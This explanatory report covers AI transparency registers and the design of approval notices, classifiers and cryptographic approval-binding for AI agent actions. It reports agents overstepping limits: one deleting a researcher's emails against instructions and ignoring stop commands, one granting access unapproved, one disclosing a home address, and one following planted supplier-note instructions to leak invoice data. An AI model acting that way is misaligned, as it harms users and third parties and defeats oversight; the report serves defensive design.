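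Participants wanted every category of information to be available somewhere, but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. One woman over 65 said she would not be particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but that the fullest information must be there for people who thought they had been treated unfairly. Some participants assumed journalists, researchers and charities would go through the details for everyone else.

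Participants resolved the tension by designing two tiers. The first describes the algorithm and its purpose, and gives people a way to find out more or ask a question. People should receive this before or when they encounter the algorithm, without having to look for it. The second tier has everything else, including data, human oversight, risks and commercial partners, on a website for anyone who wants it. Participants had ranked contact details sixth of nine categories in an online exercise, but put them in the first tier once they had to design something for people to use.

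Participants wanted more information up front when the stakes were higher. For the car park, a sign at the entrance with a link to the details was enough. For the job interviews, they wanted a notice in the application itself and later an email explaining how the algorithm had assessed the candidate. They trusted the parking system most (7.5 out of 10 on average) and the interview system least (3.9).

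With 32 people the averages mean little, and BritainThinks warns against generalising from them. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions were inconsistent. Three of those profiled in the report rated themselves likely or very likely to look up more about an algorithm once they knew it was in use. None of the three systems was an agent. Still, the researchers had paid these people to think about transparency for a month, and the general public is unlikely to be keener. The British standard also has two tiers, but both appear on the same web page, so people have to search for even the short summary.

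A record may not need many readers if the right ones use it, but Nieuwenhuizen found that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not consider the Dutch registers useful. According to Peljto and colleagues, only 5% of the entries Nieuwenhuizen studied included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Cath and Jansen (2021) had already pointed out in *Dutch Comfort* that such scrutiny often falls to a small group of underfunded and overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists.

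De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested one register entry with eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. The entry described Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It was fairly detailed, covering the datasets, the relevant laws, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The participants mapped the system together, which helped the researchers identify hazards that the entry alone would not have revealed. One was that people could be unable to contest a wrongful decision, even though the entry included the complaints procedure. This suggests that expert readers need to be able to question the operator as well as read its entry.

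Software can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to find companies' disclosures and got useful results, though they still reviewed every item by hand. But even with a perfect search tool, Tom, the passenger whose seat a colleague's agent gave up, would not have known there was something to search for.

### Old versions and general rules

Agents can change faster than people can document them. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 first appeared or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025, so parts of a snapshot from the end of 2025 are probably wrong by now. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections and archived their web sources, which lets readers see what a company was claiming at the time.

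Versioning is the best available way to deal with outdated records. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) want every register to include the date of the last update as a core field. Peljto and colleagues describe a more thorough proposal for a German national register, which would time-stamp and version all its data along two timelines. Databases of this kind store both the period in which a statement was true and the date on which someone entered it. If an operator removed an approval step on 3 March and updated the record on 20 March, a reviewer could see that the record was wrong for 17 days. A person whose booking disappeared on 10 March could then show that the published rule no longer described how the agent worked. This works only if someone notices the error and the operator eventually enters the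 correct date.

Even a perfectly up-to-date record would have another gap, because it describes classes of action rather than individual actions. The operator of Maria's travel agent might have published a rule that account holders see the names of all passengers before a cancellation. Tom could read this and still not know whether Maria saw his name. If he learned that the agent made mistakes in 2% of test cancellations, he would not know whether it made one in his case.

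General records are useful for some decisions. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a shared calendar needs the general rule, and a record of one event would be a poor substitute. Shi and DiFranzo therefore suggest asking the same questions twice, first about a class of action on a documentation page and then about one event in an action record. Together, the two can establish more than either alone. If the log shows that Maria's prompt contained no names, comparing it with the published rule shows that the cancellation was not just unfortunate but a breach of the operator's own policy.

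### The operator's own account

In most registers, the organisation that uses a system also writes its entry, and Peljto and colleagues note that nobody has to verify it independently. Omissions are probably a bigger problem than outright lies, and they can mislead readers even when every published entry is accurate. Cath and Jansen found that Amsterdam's entry for automated parking control left out the scanning vehicles that commercial firms operate in the city. They also criticised the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for covering mostly uncontroversial systems and excluding areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

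Operators sometimes do not know which systems they run. For *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sent freedom of information requests to the country's ten largest municipalities and found that they kept poor inventories of their algorithms. The group wants registration to be mandatory. That would deal with municipalities that register nothing (more than half, in Nieuwenhuizen's study), but a duty to publish does not ensure that the form contains the right questions or that anyone answers them.

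Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from government AI registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Almost every register has fields for the same basic facts, such as the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only two have fields for risks, and only two have fields for external evaluation. The American inventory has the broadest form, covering 21 of the 23 kinds of information the researchers looked for, but its fields were only 55% complete on average. Argentina's was 100% complete but had only five fields. A ranking by completeness would put Argentina first, so it is better to count missing fields separately from fields that operators leave blank. Peljto and colleagues repeat a recommendation from an earlier survey of European registers that operators should have to explain any missing answer.

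Outsiders can also compile their own lists. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with 168 Dutch records in a separate European collection and could confirm only nine matches. They caution that different definitions may explain much of this, and that neither list should be treated as the truth. But a journalist can still ask why a system appears on one list and not the other.

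The obvious way to check an operator's safety claims is for someone else to test the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied. HubSpot names the firm that tried to break into Breeze but publishes neither the methods nor the results, so readers can't tell how Breeze performed.

### Disclosure in place of correction

An operator may treat publication as the end of its responsibility. Peljto and colleagues cite Cath and Jansen's term "ethics theater" for visible measures with little substance that give a false sense of oversight. Shi and DiFranzo see a version of this specific to agents. Because tools and traces are already the best-documented parts of an agent, more logging looks like progress on accountability even when nobody gains the power to stop an action or repair its effects. Users and affected parties then have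 to find the error and prove it themselves, often too late to prevent the damage.

A fair objection is that correction has to start with information. Tom cannot complain to a company whose name he does not know, and an operator that publishes a complaints route has made it harder to deny that one exists. But the registers offer little support for this objection. The American inventory is the only one in Das and Guha's comparison with a field for appeals, and agencies often leave it blank.

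A transparency record works better when somebody with authority can use it. In the Netherlands, city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen with a mandate to supervise the municipality, which has to cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman can compare the Avola entry with what happened to a benefits claimant and require the municipality to explain any difference. The entry makes that investigation easier, but the municipality has to answer because of the ombudsman's mandate.

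## Deciding which actions need a notice

An ombudsman investigates after the damage is done. To prevent damage, someone needs to know about an action before the agent takes it, so the operator needs a rule for deciding which actions need a notice. The two simplest rules are to ask before every tool call and to ask once, when the principal assigns the task.

Some products ask before every call. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a restricted mode that does this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But most calls change nothing. Waghmare and Sufi analysed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks, in which agents made 8,761 calls. A rule that paused only before calls that write something would have paused 1,895 times, less than a quarter as often as one that paused before every call.

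The extra requests can make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% got through. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it isn't evidence about real reviewers, but it illustrates how a needless request can make a reviewer less reliable on later ones as well as take up time.

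Asking for approval only at the start fails because nobody yet knows which actions the agent will take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The user had not specified which job, so the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

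One compromise is to have users check the agent's work between steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people, and 81% preferred it to a single check at the end. Tasks also took 13.54% less time. But the paper's model spaces the checks to save time on work that people can redo, so it does not identify steps that can't be undone.

### One tool, several consequences

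The same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on how it is used, so a list of dangerous tools is not enough to decide which actions need a notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that uploading code to the team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) describes a file-removal tool that, depending on a setting, either moves an unwanted thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

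Sometimes even the full text of the call is not enough to tell whether an action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a plain text box, closed the browser tab and reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a rich-text editor, all three browsers lost it. Whether closing a tab can be undone therefore depends on both the browser and the type of text field.

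Tool makers can use hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own reversibility classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the labels in their catalogue. The hints cannot express that an action's effects can be offset at a price. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would have let an action proceed where the catalogue called for approval. But the catalogue is a draft. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 labels with AI help, he agreed with only 75 and rated most of the other tools' actions as harder to undo than their labels indicated.

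### Five questions about an action

People seem to agree more on what an action does than on whether an agent should ask first. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that three people who labelled tools by type of action reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Pochampally's three annotators, who judged whether an agent should act or hold back, reached 0.54 on the same measure. The two groups judged different material, so the comparison is rough, but it supports starting with questions about an action's consequences.

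The first factor is the *type of action*, such as reading, changing, deleting, sending, spending or running code. One tool may do several of these. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve types by how hard they are to undo and how much they matter, from reading (lowest) to creating further agents and giving them credentials (highest).

The *sensitivity of the data* needs its own label, because reading a bank statement changes nothing and still exposes something private.

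*Effect on others* covers whether the result stays among the user's own files or reaches another person, an outside address or something shared. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) also includes whether the action gives anyone lasting access. An operator should not leave this assessment to the agent's judgement. When Pochampally changed scenarios so that other people would see the result, ten language models acted almost as often as before. Making an action irreversible had a larger effect on most of them.

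The fourth question is whether the action can be undone, by whom, and until when. The last is how long the user will take to discover the action, since they have to discover it while it can still be undone. If the Trash deletes files after 30 days, a user who opens a folder once every three months may not notice a missing file in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility, which includes how quickly people can undo an action, as the most important criterion for automating anything.

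The entries below are examples of how an operator might answer.

| | Uploading code to the team's private store | Uploading the same code to a public site | Cancelling Maria and Tom's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Sending, internal | Publishing | Cancelling, with a partial refund |
| Sensitivity of data | Confidential | Confidential | Names and travel dates |
| Effect on others | Colleagues who already have access | The company and its customers | Tom loses his seat |
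| Possibility of undoing | Restore the earlier version | Remove the page, but not other people's copies | Rebook, if seats remain |
| Time until discovery | Next code review | Possibly months | When Tom checks in |
| Result | Log entry only | Block, unless someone entitled to publish agrees | Ask Maria and notify Tom |

The most serious answer should determine the notice, since a refund for Maria does not offset Tom's loss. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similarly graded policy. An agent may make a fully reversible change and report it afterwards, must ask before a compensable action unless it has a pre-approved budget, and may never take an irreversible action on its own. Their classifier treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible.

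### When permitted steps add up

These questions can still miss a violation if the operator applies them to one call at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent reads planted instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the request alone doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

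The researchers call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* one, such as a payment to a forbidden account, is visible in the call itself. To catch cumulative violations, their monitor tracks where data came from. If the agent makes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the file's recorded ancestry *L* includes the ancestry of them all:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

So report.csv keeps the label "raw invoice rows" even if it is renamed. The monitor keeps the label even if the agent copied nothing sensitive, which will cause some false alarms. It returns "unknown" when the history has gaps. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

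Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for a rule that paused before every write, with only nine more pauses across the harmless runs. The whole gain came from treating web page visits as a possible data leak. But this guard would let the invoice file through if the auditor was on the approved list, so it cannot replace tracking the contents.

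### An engine that labels tools

Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the server offering the tools. When they connect, the server lists each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The proxy gives this text to a language model, which labels the tool by type of action, sensitivity of data and effect on others. The proxy stores the labels. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy applies the user's rules for those labels, which can be *allow*, *ask* or *never*. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest. A tool that reads financial data (*allow*) and sends messages (*ask*) therefore makes the proxy ask the user. The proxy also asks if no rule applies or if the model's reported confidence in a label is low.

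To test the model's labels, Yan had three people label 120 tools, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of these and tested them on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels exactly matched the human set for 69.0% of the unseen tools, and its main action matched for 90.0%. Its labels for effect on others matched for 86.9%, and those for data sensitivity matched for 77.8%. Across all 120 tools, the model got the full set of action labels right for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a keyword search.

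An error rate that seems tolerable for labeling actions is less tolerable for prohibiting them. Yan simulated a *never* rule for each type of action, and the engine failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs.

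The more serious problem is that the proxy labels a tool before any call is made. A tool that uploads code gets the same labels whether the destination is private or public. The server also supplies the tool's description, and a careless or dishonest description could present deletion as tidying up. Yan did not test misleading descriptions. Even a perfect score would not rule them out, because the human labellers read the same descriptions and never ran the tools.

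Inspecting the actual call is safer but harder. Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool by the worst thing it can do and lower the class only for narrowly defined safe inputs. They warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may call a function that changes it. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, its coding agent, assesses the effect of the whole command, including any script the agent wrote earlier and is about to run. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

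### A rule for when to ask

Classification identifies the actions that might need approval. Whether a request is worth making also depends on how likely it is to help. The following rule is an illustration, not an established standard. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody can repair, *d* the chance that the person catches the error, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. Without a request, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the interruption costs *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

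*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a $500 error, the expected loss is $5. Sending the person a request is worth however much of that $5 they would prevent.

| Chance of catching the error (*d*) | Basis | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Average in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | $0.68 |
| 5% | The same experiment, after 50 or more earlier prompts | $0.25 |
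| 50% | Assumed, for an attentive reviewer | $2.50 |

If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and a request takes 30 seconds, *c* is $0.50. The agent should then ask in the first and third cases but not in the second. *Coordinates* (2013) describes an earlier use of the idea of pricing interruptions, a calendar system in which users could enter a dollar value for being disturbed.

The agent still should not simply go ahead in the second case, because the expected loss is $5. A request would reduce that only to $4.75, so the operator should look for a better safeguard, such as a spending limit, a delay or a ban. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model that multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and its spread. In that model, neither review nor undoing can substitute for prevention when the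 harm is irreversible.

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) present a more general version of such a rule. For each call, their software can act at once, run an automated check, do a trial run or ask for human approval, depending on whether the action is reversible. It picks the available option with the lowest sum of remaining risk and cost. In a simulation of 20-step tasks, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful error, compared with 14.75% when the software ranked actions by uncertainty alone and 15.53% when the researchers allowed only automated checks, whatever the action's reversibility.

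They assumed, however, that human approval removes 96% of errors and an automated check 58%. With *d* at 96%, the request in the example would be worth $4.80. If people catch only 13.6% of errors, the automated check is the better choice, even ignoring the interruption.

The illustrative rule has a more basic gap when the loss falls on someone else. Maria might put *L* at zero because she no longer wants to fly and gets a refund. Adding the price of Tom's seat would correct *L* but not *d*. If Maria doesn't realise that the cancellation includes Tom, she can't catch the error, so *d* is close to zero and an agent following the rule wouldn't ask her. The sensible course is to tell her about Tom or ask Tom himself, but the formula includes neither option.

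Some losses have no price. *AI Agents Under EU Law* ties an agent's legal obligations to the field it works in, the type of external actions it takes and whose rights they affect. A recruitment agent that rejects an applicant by email spends no money, and a fair hearing has no market value. An operator could enter a very large *L*, but with any finite *L*, a small enough *p* or *d* would still outweigh the right. It is better to settle such cases first with a fixed requirement. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that a risk score must not override absolute rules, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval.

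The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 and a 0.001% chance of losing $500,000 as equal, though few people would. *p* is usually a guess, particularly for a new agent.

### Lists, classifiers and users' own rules

The agent's own model is a poor choice for applying these distinctions while the agent is running, so the trigger for a notice should be separate from the agent. All ten models in Pochampally's tests stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

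A fixed list is fast and predictable, but it tends to ignore context. Pochampally showed this with a deliberately crude keyword rule, written after seeing the test scenarios. The rule agreed with the human annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but this score did not show how little the rule responded to context. In 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the action was reversible, the rule changed its decision in only nine pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46% to 71%.

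A learned classifier can take context into account, but it may infer permission that the user did not give. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

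Rules that users write themselves reflect their wishes but are often too broad or postpone the decision. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing nearly everything. Participants in Yan's user study were more cautious and chose *ask* for 114 of 140 rules, which leaves the decision until the agent is about to act.

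The three work better together. Claude Code's auto mode allows reading tools on a fixed list, and file edits within the project because users can review these through version control. It keeps users' narrow permissions but suspends the very broad ones, and sends most other actions to the classifier. The classifier may never approve certain listed actions, such as sending secrets outside. An operator could publish lists like these in its transparency record, where an affected party could cite them. Because it can't publish a classifier's decisions in advance, it would have to publish the error rates and log each decision as the classifier makes it.

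## What a notice must show, when, and to whom

An operator that decides an action needs a notice can choose among four forms, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds.

| Form | If nobody responds | Suits | Example for a travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | The action goes ahead | Changes that the person can fully reverse | Filing a booking confirmation in another folder |
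| Delay with a way to cancel | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | Actions that someone can undo at a modest cost | Reserving a hotel room with a small cancellation fee |
| Request for approval | Nothing happens | Actions that nobody can fully undo | Paying for a non-refundable room |
| Approval by a second person | Nothing happens | Irreversible actions that could cause a large loss, or a loss to someone other than the principal | Cancelling a reservation that includes another passenger |

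A delay protects a person only if they see the notice in time. If an agent works overnight and gives its principal ten minutes to object at 3 a.m., the notice is effectively for information only. The operator could start the ten minutes when the principal opens the notice, or require approval if they never open it.

Disclosing private information counts as irreversible, so an agent should at least ask for approval first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

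A second approver helps only if they have knowledge or authority that the first one lacks. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of Emily, who asks a company assistant for access to a customer dashboard. Emily can confirm that she wants the access, but only a designated approver can grant it. For the flight reservation that Maria shared with her colleague Tom, Tom would have been the useful second approver, since Maria's manager would have known no more about Tom's plans than she did.

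### The contents of a notice

Suppose Maria has recovered and asks her agent to find two hotel rooms for the next conference. The agent finds a hotel and is about to pay. A vague notice would read: "Your travel assistant would like to continue with your hotel. Proceed?" A complete notice for the same purchase might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Find us two rooms near the venue" |
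| What the agent will do | Book and pay for two single rooms, 9 to 12 March 2027 |
| Recipient | Hotel Aurora, Lisbon, through a booking site |
| Amount | €684 in total: rooms €630, city tax €24, booking fee €30, from the team's card |
| Effect on others | The hotel receives Tom's name and email address |
| What you cannot undo | The hotel refunds nothing after payment |
| Alternative | The same rooms with free cancellation until 7 March, €756 |
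| Time limit | The hotel holds the price until 16:30. If you do not answer, the agent books nothing |
| Choices | Book, change, refuse, ask Tom |

The first two rows show that Maria asked the agent to find rooms and that it is about to pay for them, which the vague notice doesn't show. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original words so that people don't have to compare the action with their memory of what they asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, supports this choice of contents. The study found that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

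Consumer Reports, in its principles for AI financial products, asks that users see each component of a price as well as the total before they approve, and at least one alternative with any specific financial recommendation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds an option to edit the details and a clear statement that the agent will pause if the user does not respond. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, wants people to be able to ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. The wording should also be neutral, as in Yan's prompts, which describe the action without recommending approval.

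A nine-row notice would be too long for a taxi that Maria can cancel for free. Consumer Reports says that a notice should give more detail when the stakes are higher or the action is harder to undo, so the taxi might need only a price and a cancel button. General terms that the user accepted when opening the account do not replace the notice in either case.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a notice's contents matter. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four designs. Each volunteer decided on twelve requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

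| What the notice showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design combined the relevant steps in one statement, for example that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteers had to judge for themselves whether this broke the instructions.

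Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last design led to 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals than the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each design was tested on only 20 people, who saw far more bad requests than most users ever will. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two designs each led to 7 bad approvals out of 30. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

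### What current products do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026. That count doesn't show whether the prompts appear when users expect them, which Michael and Roesner tested in five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set up new accounts, connected a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked for simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting and again after withdrawing permission.

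ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's desktop agent Codex asked for approval by default. Users could switch on an automatic reviewer instead, but only for all tools in a session at once.

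Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as requiring no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is easy to delete, so the missing prompt did little harm by itself. But someone who has chosen "Needs approval" may take the absence of a prompt to mean that the agent has done nothing.

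Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission before deleting files in a folder. But contrary to the warning in the permission prompt, the permission stayed with that session and applied again whenever the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to withdraw the permission within the app. A notice therefore also needs to state accurately how long permission lasts.

These companies change their products often, and the researchers could not inspect the code, so some of the details may no longer apply.

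### Before the commit point and outside the model

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told the agent, OpenClaw, which ran on a Mac mini, to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but started deleting emails when she connected it to her main inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. In a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), she wrote that she had to run to the computer.

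Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses earlier text to fit the limited amount a model can take in. If she is right, the condensed text probably left out her instruction or gave it little weight.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the case as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a critical safety rule. This describes the outcome fairly but overstates the rule's strength. Yue's instruction was only text in the model's input, and no other safeguard checked the model's output before the emails were deleted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* compares such rules to asking the agent to promise to behave.

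Surapani and colleagues argue that a checkpoint outside the model should decide whether to allow an action at the moment of the tool call. In Yue's case, the mail tool could have refused every deletion without a valid approval from a screen the agent could not operate. Compaction might still have led the agent to request the deletions, but the emails would have survived. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access to its tools, because another message to the model may have no more effect than the first.

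Biometric Update's article describes a similar failure that nobody foresaw because the agent was trying to help. In a test, the agent was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried within seconds to grant the access directly. The article recommends a design in which the dashboard application recognises the caller as an AI agent and refuses. The agent's login can only check who has access, and a separate service changes access after the designated person approves. For riskier requests, approval requires something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a physical device or a face scan.

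A notice can also come too early, for instance before the agent has chosen a hotel. It should come after the agent has settled every detail and before the commit point, and those details must not change afterward.

### Tying the approval to the action

Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who gave the approval, but she approved the order as it stood before those changes. The system can prevent this in six steps, shown here for Maria's hotel.

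1. **Freeze the details.** The harness, the program that runs the agent, stores the exact call: hotel, dates, guests, room type, terms, price and card. It uses the booking site's own identifiers, since two hotels can have the same name.
2. **Display them.** The approval screen takes its contents from the stored call. A notice that the agent composes itself can mislead, so its facts should come from the system that executes the action.
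3. **Record the approval.** When Maria agrees, the system stores her identity, the time, the notice she saw and a cryptographic fingerprint of the call.
4. **Limit it.** The approval expires after, say, ten minutes and works only once.
5. **Compare before execution.** The booking tool calculates the fingerprint of the call it has just received and checks it against the approved one.
6. **Ask again if anything differs.** The tool makes no payment, and Maria receives a new notice that highlights the change.

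If *p* is the approved call, *q* the call about to run, *H* the function that calculates the fingerprint, *t* the current time, *T* the expiry time and *n* the number of times the agent has already used the approval, the tool acts only when

*H*(*q*) = *H*(*p*), *t* ≤ *T* and *n* = 0

The comparison can only detect changes to details included in *p*. If Maria approves sending a file called budget.xlsx and the call contains only that name, the agent could change the figures and send the file under the same approval. The fingerprint therefore also has to cover the file's contents.

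Exact matching can also be too strict. If the exchange rate moves by a few cents, Maria has to approve the same hotel twice. Tsipursky would cancel an approval only after a material change, but somebody has to define "material" beforehand. It may be simpler for the notice to show a €700 limit for Maria to approve, and for the tool to check that limit and match everything else exactly.

Circumstances can change while the call stays the same, so in Emily's case the service that grants access rechecks that she still works on the customer's account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If she has moved to another account, the process pauses for review.

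Single use creates a problem when a connection fails. The hotel may have accepted Maria's booking without the confirmation reaching the agent, which then tries again. A system that didn't recognise the retry would book four rooms. In Emily's case, the request system recognises an identical retry and returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The agent then checks whether she can open the dashboard, because a licence or account restriction may still block her after the approval, and tells her if it can't check.

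### Payments in Europe

European payment law already requires this sort of tie between an approval and an action. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it *dynamic linking*. Where the rule applies to an online payment, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, accept the code only once, and reject it if either changes. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees. An agent with Maria's code for €684 to the hotel could not use it to pay €784 or someone else.

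But the code covers only the amount and the payee. If the agent replaced a refundable room with a non-refundable one from the same hotel at the same price, the code would remain valid. Those are the right details for addressing payment fraud, which is the rule's purpose, but an agent can also make an expensive mistake while paying the correct payee.

The exemptions suit human shoppers better than agents. A provider may skip the check for remote payments of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An agent could reach those limits in seconds, while a person might take a week. Providers may also skip the check for payees on the payer's trusted list and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. Consumer Reports wants users to get a notice before each recurring charge. This is compatible with the exemption for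 recurring payments, since a bank can tell Maria about a payment without asking her for another code.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Newer protocols also tie the approval to the contents of the shopping basket. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is probably the best developed of these. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the final basket and sends it to the shopping agent, which passes it to a "Trusted Surface". This is a screen that must run without a language model, where the user reviews the purchase and signs two *mandates*. One mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy this basket, and the other proves to the payment companies that it may pay for it. The payment mandate contains the basket's fingerprint, and the merchant compares fingerprints before completing the sale. Swapping the room type would therefore invalidate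 the approval even at the same price.

Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy when the user is absent. The user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the final basket with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the basket against the limits. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* gives the example of scarce goods that might sell out before a person could respond. Because the user approves a range of purchases, the notice can't show the exact one. It should at least show the worst purchase that the limits allow, such as the highest price with the least favourable refund terms. The Paypers reports that Mastercard and Google's companion standard, Verifiable Intent, gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation.

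The user's absence also makes it harder to ensure that a set of limits is used only once. AP2 forbids the agent to present the same limits again unless the merchant or payment company rejected the previous attempt. But elsewhere the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent to comply is weak unless another party also tracks how many times the limits are used.

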